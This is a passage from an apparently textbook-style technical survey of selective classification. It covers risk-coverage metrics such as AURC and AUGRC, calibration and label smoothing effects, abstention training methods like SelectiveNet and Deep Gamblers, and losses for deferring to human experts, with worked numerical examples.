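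Coverage at fixed risk is also easy to miscalculate when the curve crosses the limit more than once. With a limit of 0.20, the ten-case curve exceeds the limit at the fourth case and returns to it at the fifth. The largest coverage within the limit is 0.6, but a program that stops at the first violation reports 0.3. A strict limit also makes the reported coverage depend on very few cases. For example, if the most confident answer is wrong, the risk stays above 1% until the model has accepted at least 100 cases.

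Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, report an extreme case, the coverage before the first error. They trained two small image networks on 917 pictures of single cervical cells and compared the better one with an ensemble that averages the probabilities of both. The single network covered 18.3% of the cells before its first error, and the ensemble covered 72.8%. This difference depends only on where each system's most confident error fell in its confidence ranking. Over all 917 cells, the two were much closer, with 31 errors for the single network and 25 for the ensemble.

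### The area under the curve

AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is usually computed as the average of the n selective risks, one for each point on the curve. The ten risks here add up to 1.886, so AURC is 0.189. The best possible order gives 0.113, and a random order gives 0.40 in expectation. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the expected selective risk when the required coverage is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

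Published AURC values may follow different conventions. Albzour and Lam join the points with straight lines and divide the area by the width of the coverage range, which runs from 1/n to 1. The ten cases then give 0.187, or 0.169 without the division. These differences mostly vanish on large test sets, but many papers multiply AURC by 100 or 1,000, so it helps to check the scale before comparing values.

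A lower AURC can come from better accuracy or from better ranking. Excess AURC is an attempt to isolate ranking by subtracting the AURC of the best possible order. For the ten cases it is 0.189 − 0.113 = 0.076. The subtraction does not fully remove the effect of accuracy, as a model with no ranking ability shows. If its accuracy is a, its AURC is 1 − a. With unlimited data, the best order has no errors up to a coverage of a and a risk of 1 − a/κ at any higher coverage κ, so its AURC is

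∫ (1 − a/κ) dκ, from a to 1, = 1 − a + a ln a.

The difference, the excess AURC of a random order, is −a ln a, where a is the accuracy. It is 0.306 at an accuracy of 0.60 and 0.049 at 0.95, although the ranking is equally useless at both accuracies. Dividing a ranking's excess AURC by that of a random order gives a normalised value, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. For the ten cases, the normalised value is 0.076/0.287 = 0.26.

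The AUROC of the confidences also measures ranking. It is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct prediction has the higher confidence (20/24 = 0.833 here). In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) show why it can mislead when models differ in accuracy. They changed some of a 100-layer network's least confident correct predictions on CIFAR-10 into errors. The altered model can't be better than the original at any threshold.

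| Correct answers changed to errors | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | AURC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 0.605 |

AUROC improves as the model gets worse, because the new errors all have low confidence and are easy to separate from the correct answers. AURC gets worse, as it should, but excess AURC also improves, falling from about 0.33% for the original predictions to 0.30% after 300 changes, using the formula above.

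The conflict between AUROC and AURC is less of a problem when two models have the same accuracy. Ding and colleagues prove that, in that case, if one model's ROC curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere, so is its risk–coverage curve, and vice versa. If the curves cross, AUROC and AURC may still favour different models.

### Does AURC count confident errors too heavily?

An error on a very confident case raises almost the whole curve, most of all at the left end, where selective risk divides by few answers. Suppose case 1 in the table had been wrong and case 4 right. The number of errors would be the same, and confidence would still put 17 of the 24 correct–wrong pairs in the right order. But AURC would nearly double, from 0.189 to 0.372, which is almost as bad as a random order.

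Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this makes AURC unsuitable for comparing methods. They argue that a good measure should improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same, and they give an example in which AURC improves although accuracy and ranking both get worse. Such an example needs only ten cases. Suppose each model's cases are numbered from most to least confident, and model A gets cases 1, 8, 9 and 10 wrong, while model B gets cases 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 wrong.

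| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| AURC | 0.358 | 0.302 |
| AUGRC | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Model B is less accurate than model A and ranks its answers less well, but it has the better AURC because model A's most confident answer is wrong.

The last row is their replacement, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. Generalised risk is the number of errors among the accepted cases divided by all n cases, including the unanswered ones. For the original ten cases it is 0 for the first three points, then 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which gives an average of 0.14. This curve never falls, since accepting another case can't remove an error.

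With accuracy a, and with unlimited data, AUGRC has a closed form:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

For the ten cases this gives (1/6)(0.24) + ½(0.16) = 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, while averaging the ten points gives 0.14. The average is higher because it treats the curve as steps, which adds (1 − a)/(2n). This difference is 0.02 here and at most 0.00005 with 10,000 cases. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives exactly 0.12.

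AUGRC is half the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, both are errors, or only one is an error and it has the higher confidence. The formula's first term is zero for a perfect ranking, and only better accuracy can reduce the second.

AURC and AUGRC weight errors very differently. Let G be the share of cases whose confidence is no higher than that of a given case. The model accepts the given case at every coverage κ from 1 − G to 1. If the model gets this case wrong, the error adds the same amount to generalised risk at each of these coverages, so its weight in AUGRC is G. Selective risk is generalised risk divided by κ, so the error's weight in AURC is ∫ dκ/κ from 1 − G to 1, or −ln(1 − G). This weight also appeared in the AURC training loss.

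| Position of the error | G | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the ranking | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.9999 | 9.21 | 1.00 |

Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing confidence on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, a method with a learned abstention score moved from eighth place to third. It was more accurate and ranked its answers better than another method that ranked fifth under AURC. Its poor AURC came from a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may amplify mistakes in the test labels. On all six ordinary test sets, however, the same method or tied methods ranked first under both measures.

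The arguments for AURC predate this criticism. Ding and colleagues recommended it over AUROC because it reflects accuracy as well as ranking and works with other losses, such as a measure of segmentation quality. AUGRC has both advantages, and it passes their test with the altered network because an extra error can never lower generalised risk. The interpretation by Franc and colleagues is a better defence of AURC. If a user cares about selective risk and all coverages are equally likely, then AURC is the quantity to minimise, and a confident error deserves its large weight because it does harm at almost every coverage.

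At any single coverage, selective risk and generalised risk put models in the same order, because they differ only by a factor of κ. The dispute is about how to combine coverages. The earlier points system, with an error penalty of λ, helps to settle it. The score per case is

κ − (1 + λ) × generalised risk.

For any fixed λ, then, the model with the lower AUGRC has the higher average score over all coverages. This makes AUGRC the better default for comparing methods with no particular use in mind. AUGRC is not very sensitive to performance at low coverage, because generalised risk at a coverage of 0.1 can't exceed 0.1. For applications that operate there, the relevant part of the curve is more informative, and Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over only the range of interest. Neither AURC nor AUGRC distinguishes between types of error unless the designer changes the loss. In cancer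 screening, missing an abnormal cell is worse than raising a false alarm. Albzour and Lam's ensemble had half the AURC of the single network, but it missed 14 abnormal cells while the single network missed 10.

### How accurately a test set measures AURC

A test set gives only an estimate of the AURC that the model would have on unlimited data. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the weight −ln(1 − G) and studied two ways to estimate it. Number the n cases from the least confident (r = 1) to the most confident (r = n). The two estimated weights are

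- 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − r + 1), a sum of r terms;
- −ln(1 − r/(n + 1)).

AURC is the average of each case's loss multiplied by its weight. When the weights are computed as sums, this exactly equals the usual average of selective risks. Case 4, for instance, has r = 7 and a weight of 1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/4 = 1.096, so this one error contributes 0.110 of the total AURC of 0.189. The logarithm gives the same case a weight of 1.012. Using logarithmic weights always gives a lower estimate of AURC if there are any errors, and for the ten cases that estimate is 0.176.

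Both weights are biased in general, too high for cases near the bottom of the ranking and too low near the top. With the sum, the mean squared error of a weight is about G/(n(1 − G) + 1). This error shrinks as n grows for any fixed G below 1, but for the most confident case it approaches π²/6, or about 1.64. The top of the ranking, which AURC weights most heavily, is therefore also the hardest part to measure.

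Zhou and colleagues proved that both estimates converge to the true AURC at a rate of √(ln n / n), provided that the average squared loss is finite. An ordinary average converges slightly faster, at 1/√n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 test cases reduces 1/√n by a factor of 10 and √(ln n / n) by a factor of 7.7. Zhou and colleagues also split test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases, and both estimates approached the value for the full test set as the batches grew. A simpler lower bound on AURC, which Franc and colleagues had proposed for training, stayed well below that value and did not reliably approach it.

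Predictions from several models should be pooled into one curve only with care. Albzour and Lam trained five versions of each network on different parts of the data. The single network's AURC averaged 0.0045 over the five test sets but was 0.0072 when they pooled all the predictions. Each version had its own temperature, so a confidence of 0.95 from one did not mean the same as 0.95 from another.

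### Good calibration, poor ranking

Changing the confidences without changing their order leaves the curve the same, as in the earlier squaring example. The table compares four sets of confidences for the same ten answers. The third row splits the cases at 0.80 and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its group, a correction called histogram binning. The ECE uses the groups above and below 0.80, except in the last row, which has one group. Tied cases are in random order.

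| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.175 | 0.210 | 0.189 |
| Squared | 0.024 | 0.170 | 0.189 |
| 0.80 for cases 1–5, 0.40 for cases 6–10 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.271 |
| 0.60 for every case | 0 | 0.240 | 0.400 |

Binning removes the calibration error and slightly improves the Brier score, but AURC gets much worse because the model can no longer rank cases within a group. For this reason, Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for selective classifiers. The Brier score penalises the constant 0.60, but not enough to show how bad it is for abstaining.

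Real systems can also have a better risk–coverage curve but worse calibration. Albzour and Lam's ensemble had an average AURC of 0.0022, compared with 0.0045 for the single network, and did better on all five test sets. But its ECE was 0.034, compared with 0.025. Averaging two networks' probabilities pulls confidences towards the middle, which made these already underconfident networks worse calibrated. It also lowers the confidence of an error that only one of them makes. The comparison used 917 images and only two networks, which is too little evidence to conclude that ensembles usually harm calibration.

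Temperature scaling is a borderline case, because it can reorder cases when there are three or more classes, as an earlier example showed. The reason is visible in the formula for the top class's confidence,

c = 1 / (1 + Σ ρ^(1/T)),

where ρ is the ratio of another class's original probability to the top one's, and the sum runs over the other classes. Raising T increases small ratios proportionally more than ratios near 1. A case with several weak rivals therefore loses more confidence than one with a single close rival.

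Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to have little effect, since any two cases change places only at particular temperatures. But a large change in T can pass many of those temperatures, so the effect is worth measuring. In their tests with three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling clearly improved ECE but left excess AURC almost unchanged. They also cite one group that found calibration can make abstention worse and another that found temperature scaling can improve it.

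### Label smoothing damages the ranking

Label smoothing can reduce overconfidence and often raises accuracy. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that it also makes confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They trained two kinds of network on ImageNet and one to label every pixel in street scenes, varying only the strength of the smoothing. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate at high coverage but raised it at low coverage, and stronger smoothing did more damage. With a 1% limit on selective risk, every smoothed ImageNet model had close to zero coverage.

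The damage was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and looked at the most confident 10% of predictions (9,088 images).

| Smoothing strength | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Selective risk at 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
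| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

This is surprising at first, because the softened targets keep the order of the true probabilities. A network that fitted them perfectly would rank cases as well as before. Xia and colleagues trace the problem to networks that fit some inputs better than others. Compared with plain log loss, smoothing of strength ε adds a gradient that pushes down the raw score of the predicted class by an amount proportional to

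ε(q − 1/K),

where q is the true probability that the prediction is correct and K is the number of classes. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is about 0.095 when q is 0.95 and 0.050 when q is 0.5. If the network gives two such predictions the same confidence, training pushes down the better one almost twice as hard. Wrong answers then end up too high in the ranking.

The explanation fits a pattern in the trained networks. Among predictions with the same softmax confidence, the wrong ones tended to have higher top raw scores in the smoothed model, while the model trained on plain log loss showed little difference. The raw scores thus contain information about errors that the softmax discards. Logit normalisation, a method by Cattelan and Silva, uses this information. It subtracts the average raw score, divides by a measure of the scores' overall size, and ranks cases by the largest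 result. At equal softmax confidence, this tends to rank predictions with high raw scores lower. The method recovered most of what the smoothed models had lost and did little for the others. The normalised score is not a probability, so a designer must calibrate it before applying the formula for t.

Many standard ImageNet training recipes include label smoothing. Xia and colleagues suggest this is one reason some highly accurate public models are surprisingly poor at abstaining. Before adding a threshold to a downloaded model, it is worth finding out how the model was trained or drawing its risk–coverage curve.

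### The distance from a perfect ranking

In the ten-case table, the last two columns differ by 0.20 at a coverage of 0.5 and by 0.167 at 0.6. Rabanser and Papernot call this difference the selective classification gap. Its average over all coverages is the excess AURC. The best order in the last column uses hindsight, because it puts the answers that turned out to be correct first. Even a model that output every true probability q would usually do worse.

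To measure how much of the gap better ranking could close, Rabanser and Papernot define the ranking error at a given coverage as the average q of the cases the model should have accepted minus the average q of those it did accept. In the earlier example, half the cases have an error probability of 0.02 and half have 0.10. At a coverage of 0.5, a model that can't tell the halves apart has a selective risk of 0.06, compared with 0 for the hindsight order. Accepting only the easy half would reduce the risk to 0.02. So 0.04 of the 0.06 gap is ranking error, and no ordering based on the inputs could remove the other 0.02. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the rest of a real gap to noisy labels, a model too simple for the task, limited test data, imperfect training and changes in the data.

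Only methods that change the order in which examples are ranked by confidence can reduce the ranking error. In the tests on CIFAR-100, ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most. Self-adaptive training, which corrects doubtful labels during training, reduced it a little.

To check whether a model's ranking has room for improvement, researchers can train a small second network to predict the model's errors from its internal features. If the second network predicts errors better than the model's own confidence does, the features contain information that the confidence misses. In one experiment, there was little room for improvement on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the second network did considerably better than softmax confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but almost no better than an ensemble's confidence.

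Rabanser and Papernot also tested two sizes of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the larger model had an accuracy of 74.5% and an excess AURC of 0.082, compared with 59.6% and 0.107 for the smaller one. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap, which is true of excess AURC, but the ranking itself may not have improved. A random order would have an excess AURC of 0.219 at the larger model's accuracy and 0.308 at the smaller one's. The gap as a share of the random value is 0.37 for the larger model and 0.35 for the smaller. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the share is 0.35 for both. The larger model's advantage on these tests seems to come from making fewer errors rather than recognising them better.

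The gap also grew when the test data differed from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot found that it widened as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, and they found a further gap on tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. A curve drawn on test data that resembles the training data can therefore make abstention look more effective than it will be in use.

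## Training a classifier to abstain or to defer to an expert

The selective classifiers described so far learn to answer every case, and abstain only because a designer later puts a threshold on their confidence. A classifier can also learn when to abstain or defer during training. If a network will answer only 70% of cases, training could then focus on those cases, and if it works beside a radiologist, training could focus on the films that radiologists often misread. Training for abstention has improved little on a threshold on ordinary confidence, but training for deferral can help, mainly when the model is small or there is little data.

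### SelectiveNet: a head that selects

In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) argue for training a classifier to abstain with the example of two students preparing for an exam. The exam has ten questions, one per course topic, and each student must answer any five. One student studies only the five easiest topics, and the other studies all ten. If both put in the same effort, the first should get the better grade.

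Their network has a shared body and three sets of outputs, called heads. The prediction head gives class probabilities, and the selection head gives a single number g between 0 and 1, where a high value means "answer". The third, auxiliary head also predicts the class, but only during training. If ℓ is the log loss on a case and κ is the required coverage, the loss for the first two heads is

(Σ gℓ) / (Σ g) + 32 · max(0, κ − mean of g)².

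The first term is the average loss on the accepted cases, where g is a soft form of acceptance. The second penalizes accepting too few cases. Raising g for one case changes the first term in proportion to that case's loss ℓ minus the current average, so training lowers g on cases with above-average loss and raises it on the others.

The ten-case table illustrates both terms if we treat it as a two-class problem with a required coverage of 0.7. If g is 1 for cases 1 to 5 and 0 for the rest, the accepted cases have an average log loss of 0.495, and the penalty is 32 × 0.2² = 1.28. Also accepting cases 6 and 7 raises the average loss to 0.565 but removes the penalty, so the total falls from 1.775 to 0.565.

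The prediction head learns from each case in proportion to g, so it learns almost nothing from rejected cases. Early in training, before the network has useful features, it could settle on the wrong cases and overfit them. The auxiliary head prevents this by making the shared body learn from every case. Its ordinary log loss makes up half of the total loss.

The coverage a network reaches in training may not hold on new data. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target coverage of 75% on CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet accepted 80% of the test images. An ordinary confidence threshold set on the training images was further off, accepting 64%. To correct the coverage, one can run the network on fresh images, which need no labels, and move the cut-off on g until the network accepts the required share. With 1,000 such images, the true coverage is within about 4.3 percentage points of the target with 95% probability,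 and with 10,000 it is within about 1.4.

### Deep Gamblers: an extra class with a payoff

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, add one output to the softmax instead of a new head. They compare the classifier to a gambler at a horse race who splits a stake of 1 between the horses and a reserve. If b_y is the bet on the winner, b₀ the reserve and v the payoff per unit bet, the gambler ends the race with v·b_y + b₀. Maximising the average logarithm of this amount is the same as minimising

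−ln(b_y + b₀/v).

The classes take the place of the horses, and b₀ is the abstention score. With no reserve, the loss is ordinary log loss.

The payoff must be between 1 and the number of classes. If it is below 1, even a winning bet loses money, so the gambler should keep everything. If it is above the number of classes, the gambler should bet everything, because splitting the money evenly across all the horses guarantees a profit.

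Between these limits, the payoff sets an abstention threshold. Someone who has bet nothing gains from a small first bet only if v times the probability of winning is above 1. The network should therefore put everything into the reserve when its best class has a probability below t = 1/v. The threshold of 0.80 used throughout the ten-case example corresponds to a payoff of 1.25. With two classes, a little calculus gives the best bet above the threshold,

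b = (q − t) / (1 − t),

where q is the probability of the more likely class. At t = 0.80, a case with q = 0.90 gets a bet of 0.5 and a reserve of 0.5, and a case with q = 0.95 gets a bet of 0.75.

In a two-class network that fits this loss perfectly, the reserve falls steadily as q rises above t, so ranking those cases by reserve gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. The reserve is the same for all cases below t. The extra output therefore adds no information, and any improvement must come from the loss's effect on the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues similarly consider a better internal representation the central benefit and the abstention score secondary.

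On CIFAR-10, networks trained with a payoff below 6.3 learned to abstain on every input, so Liu and colleagues used ordinary log loss for the first 100 passes through the data before switching to the loss with the payoff. With this schedule, the best payoff was 2.2.

The table shows the percentage selective risk on CIFAR-10 for the same type of network. Liu and colleagues took the first two columns from the SelectiveNet experiments.

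| Coverage | Softmax confidence | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 |
| 0.90 | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 |
| 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

SelectiveNet needed a separate network for each coverage, while one Deep Gamblers network produced all the results in its column. The differences are small in absolute terms. At a coverage of 0.70, SelectiveNet made about 22 errors on 7,000 images and softmax confidence made about 29. The Deep Gamblers network was more accurate at full coverage, so its lower risk at coverages of 0.90 and 0.80 may not be due to better abstention.

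### Better training or better selection?

Both methods change how the network learns and which score selects cases. In 2023, Feng and colleagues separated the two effects by training networks with losses of this kind, then ignoring the learned selection score and ranking cases by the highest class probability. This selected better than the learned score at every coverage and on every dataset they tried. The benefit of the losses came from improving the classifier. They also added a penalty for spreading probability over many classes, which improved the results further.

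The widest comparison since then supports ordinary confidence. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) tested 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones, at seven coverages from 0.70 to 0.99. They divided each method's selective risk by the risk of always predicting the most common class, so that they could average results across easy and hard datasets. These are the results at a coverage of 0.70 for the methods they singled out as best and worst.

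| Method | Two classes | More than two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, averaged over an ensemble | 0.365 | 0.117 |
| Softmax confidence, one network | 0.363 | 0.127 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.564 | not among the worst two |
| Second model that predicts the loss | 0.529 | 0.256 |

The loss-predicting method trains its classifier on only half of the data and uses the other half to learn where the classifier fails, which may explain part of its poor results. On datasets with more than two classes, its relative risk was the same at a coverage of 0.70 as at 0.99, so abstaining more often did not help.

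In statistical tests, between 8 and 14 of the 18 methods were indistinguishable from the best, depending on the coverage and the type of task. The ensemble's average confidence always ranked first, but it requires training several networks. For a single network, the benchmark gives no reason to use anything other than ordinary training with a confidence threshold. This approach also lets the designer change the coverage without retraining.

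Pugnana and colleagues found that most of the methods abstained disproportionately often on the rarer class in seven two-class datasets where that class made up at most a quarter of the cases. At a coverage of 0.70, the rarer class's share of the answered cases fell to less than half its original share for 11 of the 18 methods. With SelectiveNet it fell to 0.375 of the original, so a disease present in 20% of patients would be present in only 7.5% of those who get an answer. Only the two methods designed to preserve AUC kept the proportions steady. A low selective risk can therefore come from answering mostly healthy patients, so it helps to check coverage for each class separately.

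Researchers continue to propose new training losses. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) groups SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers as "ad-hoc" methods and proposes its own loss. Any such loss can be tested with the method Feng and colleagues devised, by training with the new loss, selecting by plain confidence, and measuring how much of the gain remains.

### An abstain option in the list of answers

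Models that choose from a list supplied by the user can also abstain by choosing "none of the above", if the list includes it. *this-that-model-1.0* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) describes a model of this type from the company FLock.io. The model works like the Softplan model described earlier, and also learns from a mixture of log loss and the Brier score.

Cheng and colleagues add "none of the above" to a fraction of the training questions and remove the correct answer from only some of these, so the added option is wrong in the rest. If it appeared only when it was correct, the model could choose it every time it appeared, without using the question. Including both cases means the model has to examine the other options to determine whether the correct answer is among them.

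How often the correct answer is missing in training still matters. Suppose a designer removes the correct answer from half of the training questions that include "none of the above". A model trained on a proper score would learn that this option is right half the time when it appears. If the correct answer is missing from only 5% of lists in use, the model would choose the option too often. The designer can avoid this by matching the training proportion to the expected one, or by using a sample of real questions to correct the model's probabilities.

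"None of the above" also differs from "not sure". If the right answer is almost certainly one of two listed options, and both are equally likely, the model should give each a probability near 0.5 and the abstain option almost none. To withhold an answer in that case, the user still needs a threshold on the highest probability.

Cheng and colleagues do not report testing how well their model abstains, but they tested its probabilities in a simulation where the true chance of success is known. The mean squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities was 0.025, compared with 0.096 for a constant prediction, so a threshold on the model's probabilities would have some meaning for questions like those in the simulation.

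### When to defer

Deferral replaces the fixed value of abstaining with the value of the expert's answer. Let q again be the probability that the model's answer is correct, and let h be the probability that the expert would be correct on the same case. If consulting the expert costs d, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, the system should defer when

h − d > q.

With q = 0.7 and h = 0.8, deferring is right as long as the loss from a consultation is less than a tenth of the loss from an error. In the points system, where a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses λ, a deduction of f points for a consultation gives d = f/(1 + λ). A half-point deduction therefore cancels the expert's advantage of 0.1 at λ = 4, but at λ = 99 it cancels an advantage of only 0.005.

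If h is the same for every case, deferral is a threshold on q, and how well it works depends on the model's calibration. Suppose the ten-case classifier can defer to an expert who is right 65% of the time, and consulting the expert is free. If the model defers when its stated confidence is below 0.65, only cases 8, 9 and 10 go to the expert. The seven answers the model keeps include two errors, and the expert makes 1.05 errors on average, for a total of 3.05. But the model is overconfident, and only 40% of its five answers with confidence below 0.80 are correct. Deferring all five would therefore reduce the total to 2.75, with one model error and an average of 1.75 expert errors.

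Usually h varies, and the system has to learn where the expert is strong. Each training case then needs the input, the true label and the expert's answer. Expert errors may be rare in such data. An expert who is wrong 5% of the time makes only 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and only those 50 show the system where not to defer. Mozannar and Sontag derive a bound on the error of a system trained this way. The bound depends on the number of expert mistakes, and they take it as evidence that learning to defer needs more data than learning to abstain.

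### One loss for answering and deferring

The number of errors made by the model and expert together is the obvious thing to minimise, but it changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't work with it directly. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to add a "defer" output to the softmax and train it with a smooth loss. If s_k is the output for class k, s_D is the defer output and y is the true class, the loss on one case is

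−ln s_y − [expert correct] · ln s_D,

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The first term raises the output for the true class. The second raises the defer output, but only on cases the expert got right.

The best outputs follow from the earlier proof for log loss. Let q_k be the true probability of class k for a given input. The expected loss is

−Σ q_k ln s_k − h ln s_D.

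The weights q_k add up to 1, so with h the total is 1 + h. Dividing by that total turns the expression into an ordinary expected log loss, for a problem whose true probabilities are q_k/(1 + h) and h/(1 + h). Log loss is strictly proper, so the best outputs are exactly these:

s_k = q_k/(1 + h) and s_D = h/(1 + h).

The outputs all have the same denominator, so the defer output is the largest when h is greater than the highest q_k. This is the correct rule when consulting the expert is free. If the best class has a probability of 0.7 and the expert has a 0.8 probability of being correct, the defer output is 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 and the best class's output is 0.7/1.8 = 0.39, so the system defers.

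To account for a consultation fee, *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* replaces the bracket that weights the second term with 1 minus the cost of deferring, where the cost lies between 0 and 1. For example, suppose every consultation costs 0.1 and an expert error costs a further 0.9. Deferring to an expert who is right 80% of the time then has an expected cost of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The weight is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, so deferring is still slightly better than using a model that is right 70% of the time.

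### An expert who is right 150% of the time

Users may want to know how likely the expert is to be right, as well as where the case went. Solving s_D = h/(1 + h) for h gives the estimate

h = s_D/(1 − s_D).

Since h can't exceed 1, the defer output should never exceed 0.5, but the softmax doesn't enforce this limit. If the defer output is 0.6, the estimate of h is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which is not a probability.

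Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Capping those values at 1 still left an expected calibration error of 7.6%. Using the defer output itself as the estimate gave errors above 30%.

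The estimates are inaccurate, but the decisions can still be correct because they depend only on which output is largest. An expert's estimated accuracy matters to anyone who reviews deferred cases or must decide whether a second opinion is necessary.

Verma and Nalisnick replace the softmax with separate yes-or-no outputs, one for each class and one for the expert. Each output passes through its own sigmoid, so it lies between 0 and 1. The expert's output is trained with log loss on whether the expert is right, so its best value is h itself. In the example above, the outputs would be 0.7 for the best class and 0.8 for the expert, so the classifier would still defer.

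In the CIFAR-10 simulation, this one-versus-all loss lowered the calibration error of the expert estimate to 3.0%. Verma and Nalisnick also tested it on hate speech, galaxy images and skin lesions, and report that its accuracy was always comparable to the softmax version's and often higher. However, the class outputs no longer add up to 1, so only the probability of the top class is usable. Verma and Nalisnick warn that separate outputs may do badly when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

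### Several experts

With several experts, the system has to decide whether to defer and to whom. The best rule is still to choose the classifier or expert with the highest probability of being right, after subtracting any fee from that probability. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extends both losses by adding an output for each expert.

In the softmax version, the common denominator becomes 1 plus the sum of all the experts' probabilities of being correct. Suppose the model has a 0.7 probability of being correct and two experts have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The denominator is 2.4, and the three outputs are 0.29, 0.33 and 0.25, so the case goes to the first expert, which has the largest output.

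With several experts, an error in one expert's output also affects the estimates for the others. To estimate an expert's probability of being correct, the system divides that expert's output by 1 minus the sum of all the experts' outputs. If the second expert's output is 0.30 when it should be 0.25, that expert's estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.82. The first expert's estimate also rises, from 0.80 to 0.91, even though the first expert's output is correct. The one-versus-all version avoids this because each estimate depends on a single output, but Verma and colleagues found trade-offs between the two versions in practice.

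The shared denominator also weakens the training signal for the classifier. With ten experts who are each right 90% of the time, the denominator is 10, so even a class that is certain to be correct should get an output of only 0.1. This resembles very strong label smoothing, and it is a reason to limit the number of experts or to prefer separate outputs.

If consulting a second expert costs almost nothing, the system can send a case to more than one. Verma and colleagues use the estimated probabilities to choose a small group of experts for each deferred case, and the size of the group varies with the difficulty of the case.

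#### Training in two stages

All these losses train the classifier and the deferral decision together. When the classifier is an existing large model, retraining it may be too expensive, so a designer can keep it fixed and train only a small router that decides which cases to defer. One suitable loss raises the router's "keep" output when the classifier is right and its "defer" output when the expert is right. By the same argument as before, the best outputs are q/(q + h) and h/(q + h). With q = 0.7 and h = 0.8, they are 0.47 and 0.53, so the router defers.

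The router must be trained on examples that the classifier did not see in training. A large network gets nearly all its training examples right, so a router trained on those would learn never to defer. Mozannar and Sontag saw a similar failure with an older joint loss on CIFAR-10. The classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed constant, and the system never deferred.

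### What the guarantees mean in practice

Papers on deferral put much of their effort into proving that a loss is "consistent". Three different guarantees go by similar names.

A training loss is *Bayes consistent* if a model that minimises it exactly, with unlimited data and no limit on what the model can compute, makes the best possible decisions. Mozannar and Sontag proved this for their loss, and Verma and colleagues proved it for both multi-expert versions. An earlier approach that treats the model and experts as a weighted mixture is not Bayes consistent, so it can learn the wrong rule even with unlimited data. Bayes consistency does not guarantee that a particular network trained on a particular dataset will make good decisions.

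*Realizable consistency* covers limited models, such as linear classifiers. If some permitted classifier and deferral rule would together make no errors, minimising the loss finds a pair that is almost as good. Few real problems allow zero errors, so this property describes how a loss behaves in easy cases. A loss can have either property without the other. The mixture loss, for example, is realizable-consistent for linear models and neural networks.

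*H-consistency bounds* are the most informative of the three, because they apply to the kind of model actually in use and to losses that training has not fully minimised. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* proves them for a large family of losses. For the softmax loss with n experts, and models flexible enough to include the best rule, the bound is

excess deferral cost ≤ √2 · (n + 1) · √(excess training loss),

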